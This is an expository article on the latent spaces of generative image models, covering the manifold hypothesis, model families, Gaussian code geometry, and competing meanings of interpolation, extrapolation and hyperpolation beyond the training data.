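# Latent spaces of generative models and whether they can be used to explore beyond the training data

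## Generative models and their latent spaces

A generative image model is a neural network that produces new images resembling those in an existing collection, its training data. It computes each image from a list of random numbers. The space of all such lists is the model's latent space, and one point in it, written z, is a latent code. Changing the code changes the image, so engineers can search the latent space for an image with a desired property, or move in small steps from one image to another. Whether such a search can lead to images that the training data did not cover depends on how the model turns codes into images, and on what "cover" means.

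### Images as points

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so it is one point in a space with D = 3,145,728 axes, called image space. With the usual 256 levels per value, this space has roughly 10 to the power 7.6 million distinct points, and nearly all of them look like television static. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which every pixel value is drawn at random until a person recognises a natural image. For all practical purposes, this would never happen. Natural images do have other natural images near them, however, because slightly deforming a photograph can produce another natural image.

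The training sample is the finite set of images a model trains on. Statisticians treat it as a draw from a training distribution, a probability distribution over image space that represents the process that produced the images. This distribution has no known formula, and the sample is the only evidence about it. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability, or loosely, the part of image space where images have some chance of appearing. A cat photograph that isn't in the sample can still lie well inside the support.

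### The manifold hypothesis

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a curved surface in image space, called the data manifold, whose dimension is far lower than that of the space itself. The manifold's dimension is the number of independent ways an image can vary and remain natural. A standard test set for this idea has 698 pictures of one sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels, so each picture is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The pictures differ only in camera position (two angles) and lighting (one angle), so they should lie on a three-dimensional surface.

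One argument for the hypothesis is statistical. The number of examples that a standard method needs to estimate a distribution grows exponentially with the dimension. If images filled millions of dimensions, no dataset would be large enough, yet generative models work. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that when the data lie on a surface, the number grows exponentially with the surface's dimension instead. The argument is indirect because it shows only that images have some strong structure, and a thin surface is one candidate.

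Direct measurements put the dimension well below the number of pixels, but some of them differ by a factor of ten. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites a 2021 estimate of 25 to 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But the estimators are unreliable even when the true dimension is known. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight of them. They return values from 3.5 to 25.7 for the face pictures, where the answer should be three, and from about 8 to 85 for handwritten copies of the digit 1, which have 784 pixels each. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a newer method, which estimates the dimension from a trained diffusion model, gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. It also reports that an older method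 based on maximum likelihood gives values that are far too low.

The newer method estimates dimension from how the density of the distribution changes when Gaussian noise is added to every image. When the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the noisy density at a point on a surface of dimension k scales as σ to the power k − D, because the noise spreads the probability into the D − k directions that lead off the surface. The slope of the log density against log σ is therefore k − D, and a diffusion model supplies the quantities needed to compute it. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) proved in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that the slope gives the correct dimension under mild conditions, even when the data lie on several separate surfaces of different dimension.

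Real images probably don't lie on a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image datasets form a disconnected set whose dimension changes from region to region. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025), Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli trained a network to estimate the log probability of 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures and examined the neighbourhood of individual images. Around some images, the probable region has the full dimension of image space out to a non-negligible distance, while around others it stays low-dimensional even at scales finer than one step of pixel brightness. Mathematical treatments still usually assume exact surfaces. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges that real images only concentrate near a surface, but assumes an exact one because noise well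 above the data's thickness hides the difference. Being "off the data manifold" is therefore a matter of degree for real images, and in some places the phrase may have no clear meaning.

### The generator and the push-forward

The generator G is the learned map from a latent code z to an image x = G(z). The prior is the fixed probability distribution from which the codes are drawn, usually a standard Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The number of latent coordinates is d.

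G and the prior together define a distribution over images, called the push-forward of the prior through G. The probability of any set of images is the prior probability of the codes that G maps into that set. Drawing z from the prior and computing G(z) gives a sample from this distribution.

A toy case shows what the map does. Let the latent space be a line, and let G(z) = (z, z²), so that an "image" has two pixels. Every output lies on a parabola, which has no area at all in the two-dimensional image space. G also decides how densely the outputs lie along the curve. Near z = 0 the map carries a short stretch of line to a stretch of curve of about the same length. Near z = 1 it stretches the line by a factor of √5, so the probability thins out by the same factor. For a smooth map that never sends two codes to the same image, the general rule is

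p(x) = p(z) / √det(JᵀJ),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that says how each pixel changes when each latent coordinate changes. When d equals D, the denominator becomes |det J|. Places where G stretches strongly are also places where a small change in the code changes the image a great deal.

Engineers fix the prior over the latent space before training begins, and it can be the same Gaussian for a model of faces and a model of galaxies. Training changes only the generator G, so it is inaccurate, taken literally, to say that a model "learns the distribution as a latent space". The prior and G together define the learned distribution, and the latent space without G contains no information about images. The learned distribution also doesn't determine which code each image has. Rotating the latent space before applying G changes the code of almost every image but leaves the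 Gaussian prior, and therefore the distribution over images, unchanged.

The reachable set is the set of all images that G can output for some code, however improbable. A Gaussian gives non-zero density to every code, so if G is continuous, the support of the model's distribution is the whole reachable set together with its boundary. However, some of those images may come from codes so improbable that nobody would draw one in the lifetime of the universe.

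### Four families of model

Most image generators belong to one of four families, which differ in how training shapes G, how large the latent code is, and whether they allow inversion (finding a code whose output is a given image).

| Family | Latent code | Dimension of the code | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | input to the decoder | the designer's choice, usually far below D | approximate, in one pass through the encoder |
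| GAN | input to the generator network | the designer's choice, usually far below D; 512 is common | no built-in method; needs a search, which can fail |
| Normalizing flow | input to an invertible network | D | exact in theory, by running the network backwards |
| Diffusion or flow matching | initial noise | D, or the size of a compressed image | approximate, by running a deterministic sampler backwards |

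A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder maps an image to a Gaussian distribution over codes, and the decoder maps a code back to an image. The training loss penalises reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each code distribution from the prior. Without the divergence penalty, the distributions could lie anywhere in the latent space, and a code drawn from the prior might decode to a meaningless image. The penalty also causes posterior collapse, in which coordinates that the decoder does not need for reconstruction revert to noise from the prior. A VAE with d latent coordinates may therefore use far fewer of them.

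In a standard VAE, the decoder outputs the centre of a Gaussian in image space, and a true sample would include pixel noise around that centre. In theory, a VAE therefore gives some probability to every possible image, including static. In practice, people discard the noise and keep the centre, so the outputs lie on a surface of at most d dimensions. This noise-free version corresponds to a generator G.

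A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A GAN has no encoder and never computes a probability density. When d is smaller than D, the outputs again form a surface of at most d dimensions, and an image that lies off this surface has no code. Because the surface is so thin, it may not overlap the data manifold, in which case the original training objective gives the generator no gradient. Later GANs replaced this objective with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other and so still provides a gradient when the two do not overlap.

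Normalizing flows are invertible by construction, so every point of image space has exactly one code, and the code must have as many coordinates as the image (3,145,728 in the example above). The formula for p(x) gives the exact probability density of any image, and training maximises that density over the training sample. However, a well-behaved invertible function cannot map a D-dimensional space onto a lower-dimensional surface. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that if full-dimensional densities approach a distribution on such a surface, they must grow without limit near it and fall towards zero elsewhere. A flow can therefore reach a high likelihood by finding the surface, even if it places the probability incorrectly along it. The same difficulty causes numerical errors, so trained flows often fail to invert in practice even though they are invertible in theory.

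Diffusion models, the basis of most current image generators, build G out of many small steps. Training adds Gaussian noise to images, at levels from slight to total, and a network learns to remove it. The network thereby estimates the score, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy images, which points towards more probable images. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the score as the noise level falls to zero.

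Many samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, so the initial noise does not determine the image, and a full latent code would also have to include all the later noise. A deterministic variant follows an ordinary differential equation, so the initial noise alone determines the image. In this case, z is the initial noise and G is the entire sampling run. Flow matching arrives at a similar equation more directly. It trains a network on points (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ along the line between a training image x₀ and a noise vector x₁. The network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the point and t alone. Generation starts at the noise and follows the predicted directions in reverse. Running either equation from image to noise gives a code for the image, with some error because the computer takes finitely many steps.

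Diffusion models are much better than flows at generating points on a thin surface, and recent mathematics partly explains why. In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) considered data on a smooth closed surface and a network whose estimate of the score is badly wrong. They proved that the usual sampler, which adds fresh noise, still converges to the surface as long as the error is everywhere less than half the size of the true score. With discrete steps whose length shrinks geometrically, convergence holds for any relative error below 100 percent. Near the surface, the true score points toward the closest point on it, and an error smaller than the score cannot reverse that pull. The sampler may still visit the wrong parts of the surface too often, so it can recover the support without recovering the distribution. The theorem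 requires the error bound to hold at every point and noise level, which nobody can check for a real network because the true score is unknown.

### What "latent" means in a text-to-image model

The term "latent space" has a fairly clear meaning for a VAE or a GAN, but writers use it for several different spaces in text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion.

The initial noise is the sampler's random input and has the same role as z in a GAN. From here on, "latent space" means the space of this noise unless stated otherwise.

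A separate text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, called the text embedding, which the image model uses at every step. With the encoder CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, the embedding is an array of 77 by 1,024 numbers, according to *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026). A model of this kind has, in effect, one generator per prompt, because for a fixed prompt G maps the Gaussian prior to a distribution of images for that prompt.

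Latent diffusion models are named for the compressed image, or latent, that they work on instead of pixels. An autoencoder is first trained to shrink pictures, and the diffusion process then runs on the small version. In Stable Diffusion, the compressed image has four channels and one eighth of the original height and width, as *LGTM* (2026) describes. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a 48-fold reduction. The initial noise has the same shape as the compressed image, which is one reason the two are confused. Sampling starts from this noise, a structureless Gaussian, and ends with something close to a miniature of the picture, which the decoder then enlarges.

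Compression also eases a numerical problem. At the end of sampling, a diffusion model has to bring its point onto a surface with no thickness, and the score grows without limit. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained one diffusion model on the 3,072 pixel values of small CIFAR-10 photographs and another on a 256-number compression of them, and the score was far better behaved in the compressed space. The diffusion model is still needed to learn which parts of the compressed space the real images occupy. The autoencoder's encoder may leave other parts empty, and its decoder can turn points from those parts into images off the data manifold.

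Internal activations are the values that the denoising network computes as it runs. They change at every sampling step, and in many designs some of the information bypasses the narrowest layer, so no single layer contains all of it. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) describes an experiment that generates two images in parallel and copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second, for each layer in turn. Some layers turn out to control the image's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface detail. The layers that control each of these vary from model to model.

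Schaerf also asked whether each of these spaces behaves as people expect of a latent space, with sensible images everywhere and similar images close together. The initial noise meets these expectations only partly. Any Gaussian sample gives a reasonable image, but a small change to the noise can produce a completely different one, and for a given prompt the noise mainly affects composition. The compressed image space meets them less well, since random values in it do not decode to pictures. These judgements are based on a few illustrative manipulations, so they are better evidence that the spaces differ than of how much they differ.

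### Where Gaussian codes lie

In a high-dimensional latent space with a Gaussian prior, most codes lie in a thin shell around the centre, and hardly any lie near the centre itself. The squared length of a code is the sum of its d squared coordinates, each with average 1, so it averages d, and the length is close to √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7 whatever the dimension. With 512 coordinates, the typical length is 22.6, and nearly every code drawn from the prior has a length between 20.5 and 24.8.

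The density is nevertheless highest at the origin, where it is about 10¹¹¹ times higher than on the shell for 512 coordinates. But the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁵¹¹, so there is so little volume near the origin that samples practically never fall there. Probability density is therefore a poor guide to which codes are typical.

The shell explains a well-known failure. To blend two images, the obvious method is to walk in a straight line between their codes. Two independent Gaussian codes in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the point a fraction t of the way along has length √d · √(t² + (1 − t)²). Halfway between two 512-dimensional codes this is 16.0, about nine standard deviations short of the typical 22.6. The line cuts through the hollow interior. A generator that trained only on codes from the shell has had no training there, and the images along the way are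 often implausible. The common remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc at roughly constant length. With θ for the angle between the two codes, the path is

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · z₁ + sin(tθ) · z₂] / sin θ.

To produce a good image, a code must have a typical length and also resemble a Gaussian sample in many other statistical respects. In *Linear Combinations of Gaussian Latents in Generative Models*, Bodin, Ek and Moss (2024) rescaled random codes for two versions of Stable Diffusion to the single most likely length, and the images stayed realistic. Generation failed when they used a code of that length with the same number in every coordinate. It also failed at the origin, the point of highest density.

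The same paper proposed a correction that covers any weighted combination of codes. A weighted combination of independent codes from a standard Gaussian is also Gaussian, with variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. Dividing the combination by the square root of that sum restores the variance to 1. At the halfway point between two codes, both weights are ½ and their squares sum to ½, so the division lengthens the code from 16.0 back to 22.6. The same rule lets a user choose a few images and explore only the flat subspace of the latent space that their codes span.

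All of this assumes that the starting codes were typical, but codes from inversion often are not, either because of numerical error or because the image is unlike the model's training data. Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 ImageNet photographs and used a standard statistical test to check whether the numbers in each code could have come from a Gaussian. Some codes failed the test but still reproduced their photographs well. These codes were nevertheless bad starting points for exploration, because interpolating between them lowered image quality. For the crudest inversions, the result was just one photograph laid over the other.

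## What it means to go beyond the training data

Researchers use the phrase "beyond the training data" in at least seven senses. An image may be absent from the training sample, or lie outside the sample's convex hull. It may have low probability under the training distribution, lie outside that distribution's support, or lie off the data manifold. It may have a property, such as size, whose value is outside the training range, or it may combine familiar elements in a new way. An image can be beyond the training data in some of these senses and not others, and part of the long argument over whether neural networks extrapolate comes from people using different senses.

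### Phones on the Earth's surface

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) gives an example that helps separate these senses. Suppose someone plots the GPS position of every mobile phone as a point in three-dimensional space. The points occupy almost none of that space because they all lie close to the Earth's surface, which is curved and two-dimensional. The three-dimensional space corresponds to image space, each phone to a training image, and the Earth's surface to the data manifold.

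If the Earth is a smooth ball of radius R = 6,371 km, a phone on the equator and another at the North Pole can be given the positions (R, 0, 0) and (0, 0, R), measured from the Earth's centre. The straight-line midpoint between them is (R/2, 0, R/2), which is R/√2 ≈ 4,505 km from the centre and so about 1,870 km underground, where no phone could be. The midpoint along the surface, at 45 degrees north, is an ordinary place for a phone, but it is about 1,870 km from the straight line.

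The gap is much smaller for phones that are close together. If they are a distance s apart, the straight-line midpoint lies about s²/(8R) below the surface, which is 2 cm for phones 1 km apart. The average of points on a curved surface stays very close to the surface only when the points are near each other.

Places on the surface also differ in how likely they are to contain a phone. Most of the Southern Ocean is improbable, and a patch of Antarctica that nobody will ever visit is outside the distribution's support. The centre of the Earth is off the surface, although phones surround it on all sides.

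### Probability, support and properties

The weakest condition for going beyond the training data is that an output is not in the training sample. Changing one pixel of a training photograph by one brightness level is enough to meet it, so nearly every output of every generator does. The condition becomes interesting only if the output must also be some minimum distance from the nearest training image.

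Calling an image improbable requires a standard of comparison, because every individual photograph is extremely improbable. The usual standard is the density of typical training images, but it has two problems. First, a distribution may almost never produce the points where its density is highest, as the Gaussian shell illustrates. Second, density depends on how pixel values are recorded. For instance, storing the square root of each brightness value stretches some regions of image space and compresses others, which can change which of two images has the higher density.

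The support does not depend on such choices, but it cannot be determined from a finite sample. The same photographs could come from a distribution that contains nothing else, or from one that gives some density to every point in image space. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, assume the second, so for them nothing lies outside the support. They call a target "out-of-distribution" when its typical samples fall where the training distributions have low density. Other writers use "support" more loosely. Nobody knows the support of a distribution of photographs, but according to *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), moves through a GAN's latent space "cannot extrapolate entirely outside the support of the training data".

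Researchers know the support when they write the training distribution themselves. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to draw circles on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels, with the desired radius as an input. The training radii were the 16 whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. They call drawing an unseen radius inside this range, such as 12.5, interpolation, and drawing one outside it, such as 25, extrapolation. Both radii are outside the support, which contains only the 16 training values. The two tasks differ in whether the radius falls within the training range, and that range exists only once someone has chosen a property and a way to measure it.

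Sethi and colleagues also test composition, which means combining properties in ways that do not appear in the training sample. Whether a combination is new depends on what counts as an element. If a sample contains red balls and blue cubes, a red cube is a new combination of colour and shape. But if the elements are single pixel values, every possible image is a combination of familiar values.

"Extrapolate" can also describe a diffusion model's sampling process rather than the finished image. Training adds noise to the training images, so at each noise level the network's inputs lie in thin shells around those images. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured sampling runs in a model trained on ImageNet and found that they leave these shells early. In this sense, the network extrapolates for most of the run, even if the final image is ordinary.

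### The convex-hull debate

The convex hull of a sample is the set of all its weighted averages,

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N,

where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for many points in a plane it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. One definition, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) states explicitly, counts a prediction as interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

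Under this definition, neural networks that handle images almost always extrapolate. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of a dataset of realistic size.

A calculation with Gaussian data shows why a new point in high dimensions rarely falls inside the convex hull of the training data. If the training points and a new point x are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, x typically lies about √100 = 10 from the centre. Measured along the direction of x, the training points' positions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while x itself is at about 10. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, so it cannot lie further in that direction than the furthest training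 point. For x to be inside the hull, at least one training point must therefore also reach 10, and the chance of this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ per training point. The sample would need roughly 10²³ points for even one to be likely to reach that far, and one would not be enough to enclose x.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. If the sample has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, the probability that a new point falls outside the sample's convex hull approaches 1 as d grows. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100 and about 10⁴⁵⁹ for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

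The problem can remain even though images lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, using 500,000 random trials. When they drew points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through all d dimensions, the sample size needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. When they drew Gaussian points from a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding more dimensions around it made no difference. The required sample size therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which can be much higher than the dimension of the surface itself. In the simplest case, a circle, the surface has only one dimension, yet no point on it lies in the hull of any others.

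Real images gave the same result. The experimenters kept up to 147 pixel values from each image in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they kept more values, and became negligible well before they reached the full image.

Balestriero and colleagues then used the 512 numbers that a classifier trained on ImageNet computes for each picture. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of the ImageNet test pictures were inside the hull. With 20, the share fell to 26 percent. With 30, it was 1 percent for ImageNet and 14 percent for MNIST. A picture that lies outside the hull in 30 coordinates also lies outside it in all 512, so practically no ImageNet test picture was inside the full hull. They concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model will perform,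 since successful models operate outside the hull.

Test images can also lie a considerable distance outside the hull. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) computed the nearest point of the hull for each test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10; one such point was a weighted average of 26 training images. All the test images were outside the hull, and the furthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from it. The two closest training images were 701 units apart, and the average pair was 4,838 apart. Moving an image to the hull also changed the object in it. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) cites this change against the objection that such extrapolation is negligible. But Yousefzadeh calls the extrapolation moderate, because random points would lie much further out. It is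 also very different from, say, giving a handwritten digit to a model trained on CIFAR-10, which may confidently classify the digit as a cat.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted the geometry but objected to the choice of space. A surface that curves through many dimensions may look flat in its own coordinates. In the earlier toy generator G(z) = (z, z²), the code 0 is midway between the codes −1 and 1, but its image (0, 0) is one unit below the line segment between their images, (−1, 1) and (1, 1).

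To find suitable coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot took classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 numbers in its last hidden layer. An autoencoder compressed these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed all 128, and the classifier used the reconstructed numbers instead of the originals. If accuracy did not fall, the compressed version had kept what the classifier needed. Four to eight numbers were enough, and in spaces with that many dimensions nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

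When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images, so Bonnasse-Gahot could check whether being inside affected accuracy. A statistical model used hull membership and distance to the nearest training image to predict whether each test image was classified correctly. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. Networks were more likely to misclassify a test image that was far from all the training images, even if it was inside the hull.

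The two sets of results are compatible because whether a point is inside the convex hull depends on the coordinates used. Freeborn (2026) says in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that both accounts are probably right. Most predictions are extrapolation relative to the convex hull but close to interpolation on the data manifold, the sense of interpolation that the AI researcher François Chollet prefers.

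However, the low-dimensional result has limited value for generative models. The four to eight numbers keep the information a classifier needs to tell ten classes apart and may discard everything else, so two pictures that look very different can map to the same point. Also, with tens of thousands of training points in four dimensions, almost any new point from the same distribution would fall inside the hull, whether or not the data were images.

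The convex hull of the training data is a particularly bad boundary for a generator. It consists of weighted averages of training photographs, which look like multiple exposures, so most of the images inside it are unnatural blends. Nearly every good new photograph lies outside it. When Bodin and colleagues interpolated between crude inversions, they got one photograph laid over another, which is the kind of image the hull contains.

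### Hyperpolation

Ord uses the affine hull to divide the region outside the convex hull into two parts. The affine hull is the set of all weighted combinations of the data points whose weights sum to 1, including those with negative weights or weights above 1. For two points it is the infinite line through them, and for three points it is usually a plane. Interpolation takes place inside the convex hull, extrapolation outside it but inside the affine hull, and hyperpolation outside the affine hull. If all the data lie on one line in a plane, for example, any prediction about a point off the line is hyperpolation.

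These definitions concern predicting a function's value at a new point. The paper's main example is the curve f(x) = cos √(x² + 400). Replacing the 400 with y² gives the surface cos √(x² + y²), a pattern of circular ripples whose slice at y = 20 is the original curve. Infinitely many surfaces contain this curve, but the ripples have a simpler formula than the slice, so a preference for simple explanations singles them out. Similarly, a hyperbola is a slice of a cone.

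A commenter on an online posting of Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* objected that its examples are special cases, whereas interpolation works for any set of points. The paper does give two simple methods that work for any curve. One repeats the curve unchanged in the new direction, which a comment in the same discussion called general but boring. The other assumes that the function behaves the same way in both directions, so that f(x, y) = f(x) + f(y). Ord had already conceded part of the objection by suggesting that repetition may be the best answer except for slices of simpler shapes.

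Ord uses "latent space" for the data manifold, "a lower dimensional manifold that sits within the full space of potential inputs", and not for the space of a generator's codes. Machine learning models often fail badly on points off this manifold, which Ord suggests is a difficulty with hyperpolation. Because the manifold may be curved, the definitions of interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation need to follow its shape. On a sphere, the first two would go along great circles, and hyperpolation would go to a different radius. Ord adds in a footnote that interpolation and extrapolation on a sphere may differ only in degree, because a polygon drawn on a sphere has no obvious inside.

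The flat and curved definitions give different answers for the phones. The affine hull of phones all over the Earth is all of three-dimensional space, so under the flat definition nothing counts as hyperpolation, the centre of the Earth is interpolation, and the Moon is extrapolation. Under the curved definition, both the centre of the Earth and the Moon are hyperpolation.

For images, the flat definition depends heavily on resolution. N points span a flat space, their affine hull, of at most N − 1 dimensions. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Its affine hull has at most 69,999 of the 3,145,728 dimensions of image space, about 2 percent. Camera noise alone would put practically any new photograph outside the hull, so a GAN that produced an ordinary new face would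 be hyperpolating. At 64 by 64 pixels, image space would have only 12,288 dimensions. The affine hull of the same pictures would then probably fill the space, and no image, not even random static, would count as hyperpolation.

The circles show a similar mismatch. In every training image, the pixels more than 20 pixels from the centre have the background colour, and they keep it in any combination of the images whose weights sum to 1. A circle of radius 25 is therefore outside the affine hull, so Sethi and colleagues call it extrapolation, but it is hyperpolation in pixel space. If the circles have sharp edges, a circle of radius 12.5, which they call interpolation, is also outside the hull. No training circle has an edge between 12 and 13 pixels from the centre, so no combination of them can have one there.

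The curved definition avoids these results, but it requires knowing where the manifold is and how it bends. One way to estimate its curvature is to compare the planes that best fit the data at neighbouring points. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) shows that such estimates are very unreliable in high dimensions. There is also evidence that real images do not lie on a single exact manifold, which would make the problem worse.

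Interpolation and extrapolation along a curved surface occur in simpler settings. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes small networks that learned the score of points on sphere-like surfaces in up to 20 dimensions. Their samples filled the gaps between training points along the surface. In the phone example, this is like generating the midpoint at 45 degrees north, not the one underground.

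*Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* (2026) describes a model that encodes physical patterns, such as a diffusing bump, as points on a sphere. The researchers encoded a pattern at times 0 and 8, continued along the great circle through those two points, and got useful predictions for times 12 and 16. This worked only for patterns that change in place.

Ord applies hyperpolation to generative models by assuming that each one has an implicit quality function q(x), which measures how good an item is. Making something fundamentally new then means finding high-quality items off the data manifold. The high-quality training examples all lie on the manifold, so quality is much harder to assess elsewhere. Ord concludes that poor hyperpolation is a major limit on the creativity of such models.

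The evidence for this conclusion is informal. Ord contrasts the output of 2024 systems with works such as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, and notes that foundation models had apparently not produced new results in mathematics or science. AI models have since produced major new results in mathematics, so the second observation no longer supports the argument.

The quality function is also only an assumption. Image generators learn a probability distribution, which can give low density both to static and to an excellent picture in an unprecedented style. In a diffusion model, the score points away from both and towards images like those in the training data. A well-trained model would therefore rarely produce such pictures even if the network could somehow recognise their quality, so their rarity does not show that the network lacks this ability.

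Ord mentions image-to-video models as one kind of generative model that hyperpolates well. They turn a single photograph into a film by predicting pixel values at times for which the photograph has no data. This is hyperpolation relative to the photograph, but the models are trained on films, from which they learn how photographs typically continue. Ord acknowledges that the result is probably mostly interpolation and extrapolation relative to those films.

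The paper's account of evolution is closer to searching a latent space. A mutation changes an organism's genotype, an abstract code that development turns into a body, and the environment tests the result. Through many small steps, evolution has produced bodies unlike any earlier ones. A generator also turns codes into complicated objects, which a person or a program can test. But training adjusts the generator until typical codes give images like those in the sample, which works against novelty. Mutations can also lengthen a genotype, whereas the number of coordinates in a latent space is usually fixed.

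### Four hard examples

The table below applies the seven senses to four examples. The green face is a realistic face with bright green skin, for a model trained on faces with ordinary skin colours. Such a picture could be a real photograph of someone wearing face paint, but it may still lie off the narrower surface formed by the training faces. *A theory of independent mechanisms for extrapolation in generative models* (2020) describes a similar case, in which editing the last layer of a VAE gave faces fluorescent hair. That edit changed the generator G, not the latent code.

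The couch and table example comes from Soiffer and colleagues' experiment with pictures of rooms. In their hardest setting, about 1.7 percent of the training pictures contained both objects. The example in the table uses a stricter case, in which no training picture contains both. If N independent training pictures include no example of the combination, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its probability is below about 3/N, but it need not be zero.

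| Sense of "beyond" | Green face | Circle of radius 25, after training on 5 to 20 | Couch and table never seen together | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training sample | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outside the convex hull | almost certainly | yes | almost certainly | almost certainly |
| Low probability | yes | yes, zero | probably | yes |
| Outside the support | unknown | yes | unknown | for practical purposes |
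| Off the data manifold | no for photographs in general; perhaps for the training faces | no, if the curve of circles continues past 20 | no | yes |
| Property outside the training range | yes, skin colour | yes, radius | no | only for properties such as contrast between neighbouring pixels |
| New combination of known elements | yes, if other things in the sample are green | no | yes | no, unless single pixels count as elements |

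## Why a small change in the latent code can change the image a great deal

A slight change to the latent code usually changes the image slightly, but sometimes produces a completely different one. This happens mainly because generators stretch some directions of latent space much more than others, and because they have to divide one connected set of codes among groups of images that may have almost no images between them.

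### Local stretching

Near a code z, the Jacobian J gives the response of the image to a tiny step dz. The image moves by J dz, and the squared length of that move is

‖dx‖² = dzᵀ JᵀJ dz.

Mathematicians call the matrix JᵀJ the pullback metric because it carries the distance between images back to the latent space. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in latent space, and G stretches a small step along each one by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the toy generator G(z) = (z, z²), the metric is the single number 1 + 4z². A step of 0.01 therefore moves the output by 0.01 at z = 0 and by about 0.1 at z = 5.

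The Lipschitz constant of a smooth generator is the largest factor by which the generator stretches a small change in the code, over all codes and directions. It describes only the worst case, so a generator with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 may stretch small changes very little at almost every code.

The Jacobian of a large model is too big to compute in full. For Stable Diffusion at 512 by 512 pixels, it would have about 13 billion entries. In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) estimated part of the Jacobian for two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They moved the code slightly in a few random directions, generated an image each time, and divided the change in the output by the size of the step. Within the subspace spanned by these directions, the most sensitive direction accounted for almost 60 percent of the total squared stretch, and the top five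 for about 85 percent. Steps of equal length can therefore change the image by very different amounts, depending on their direction.

### Pixel distance and perceptual distance

The formula for ‖dx‖² adds up squared differences in pixel values, which exaggerates small movements of objects. For example, suppose an image shows a white disc with a radius of 100 pixels on a black background, and each pixel is 0 or 1. Moving the disc sideways by one pixel changes about 400 pixels along its edges, so the pixel distance is √400 = 20. Moving it by 200 pixels, so that it no longer overlaps its old position, gives a distance of 251. The second movement is 200 times as long, but the distance is only 12.5 times as large, and moving the disc further doesn't increase it.

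A small shift changes pixel values more when an image has fine texture. A pattern of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, becomes its own negative when it moves by one pixel. Every pixel changes as much as it can, but a viewer would hardly notice. Closing the eyes in a portrait, by contrast, changes few pixels but is obvious to anyone.

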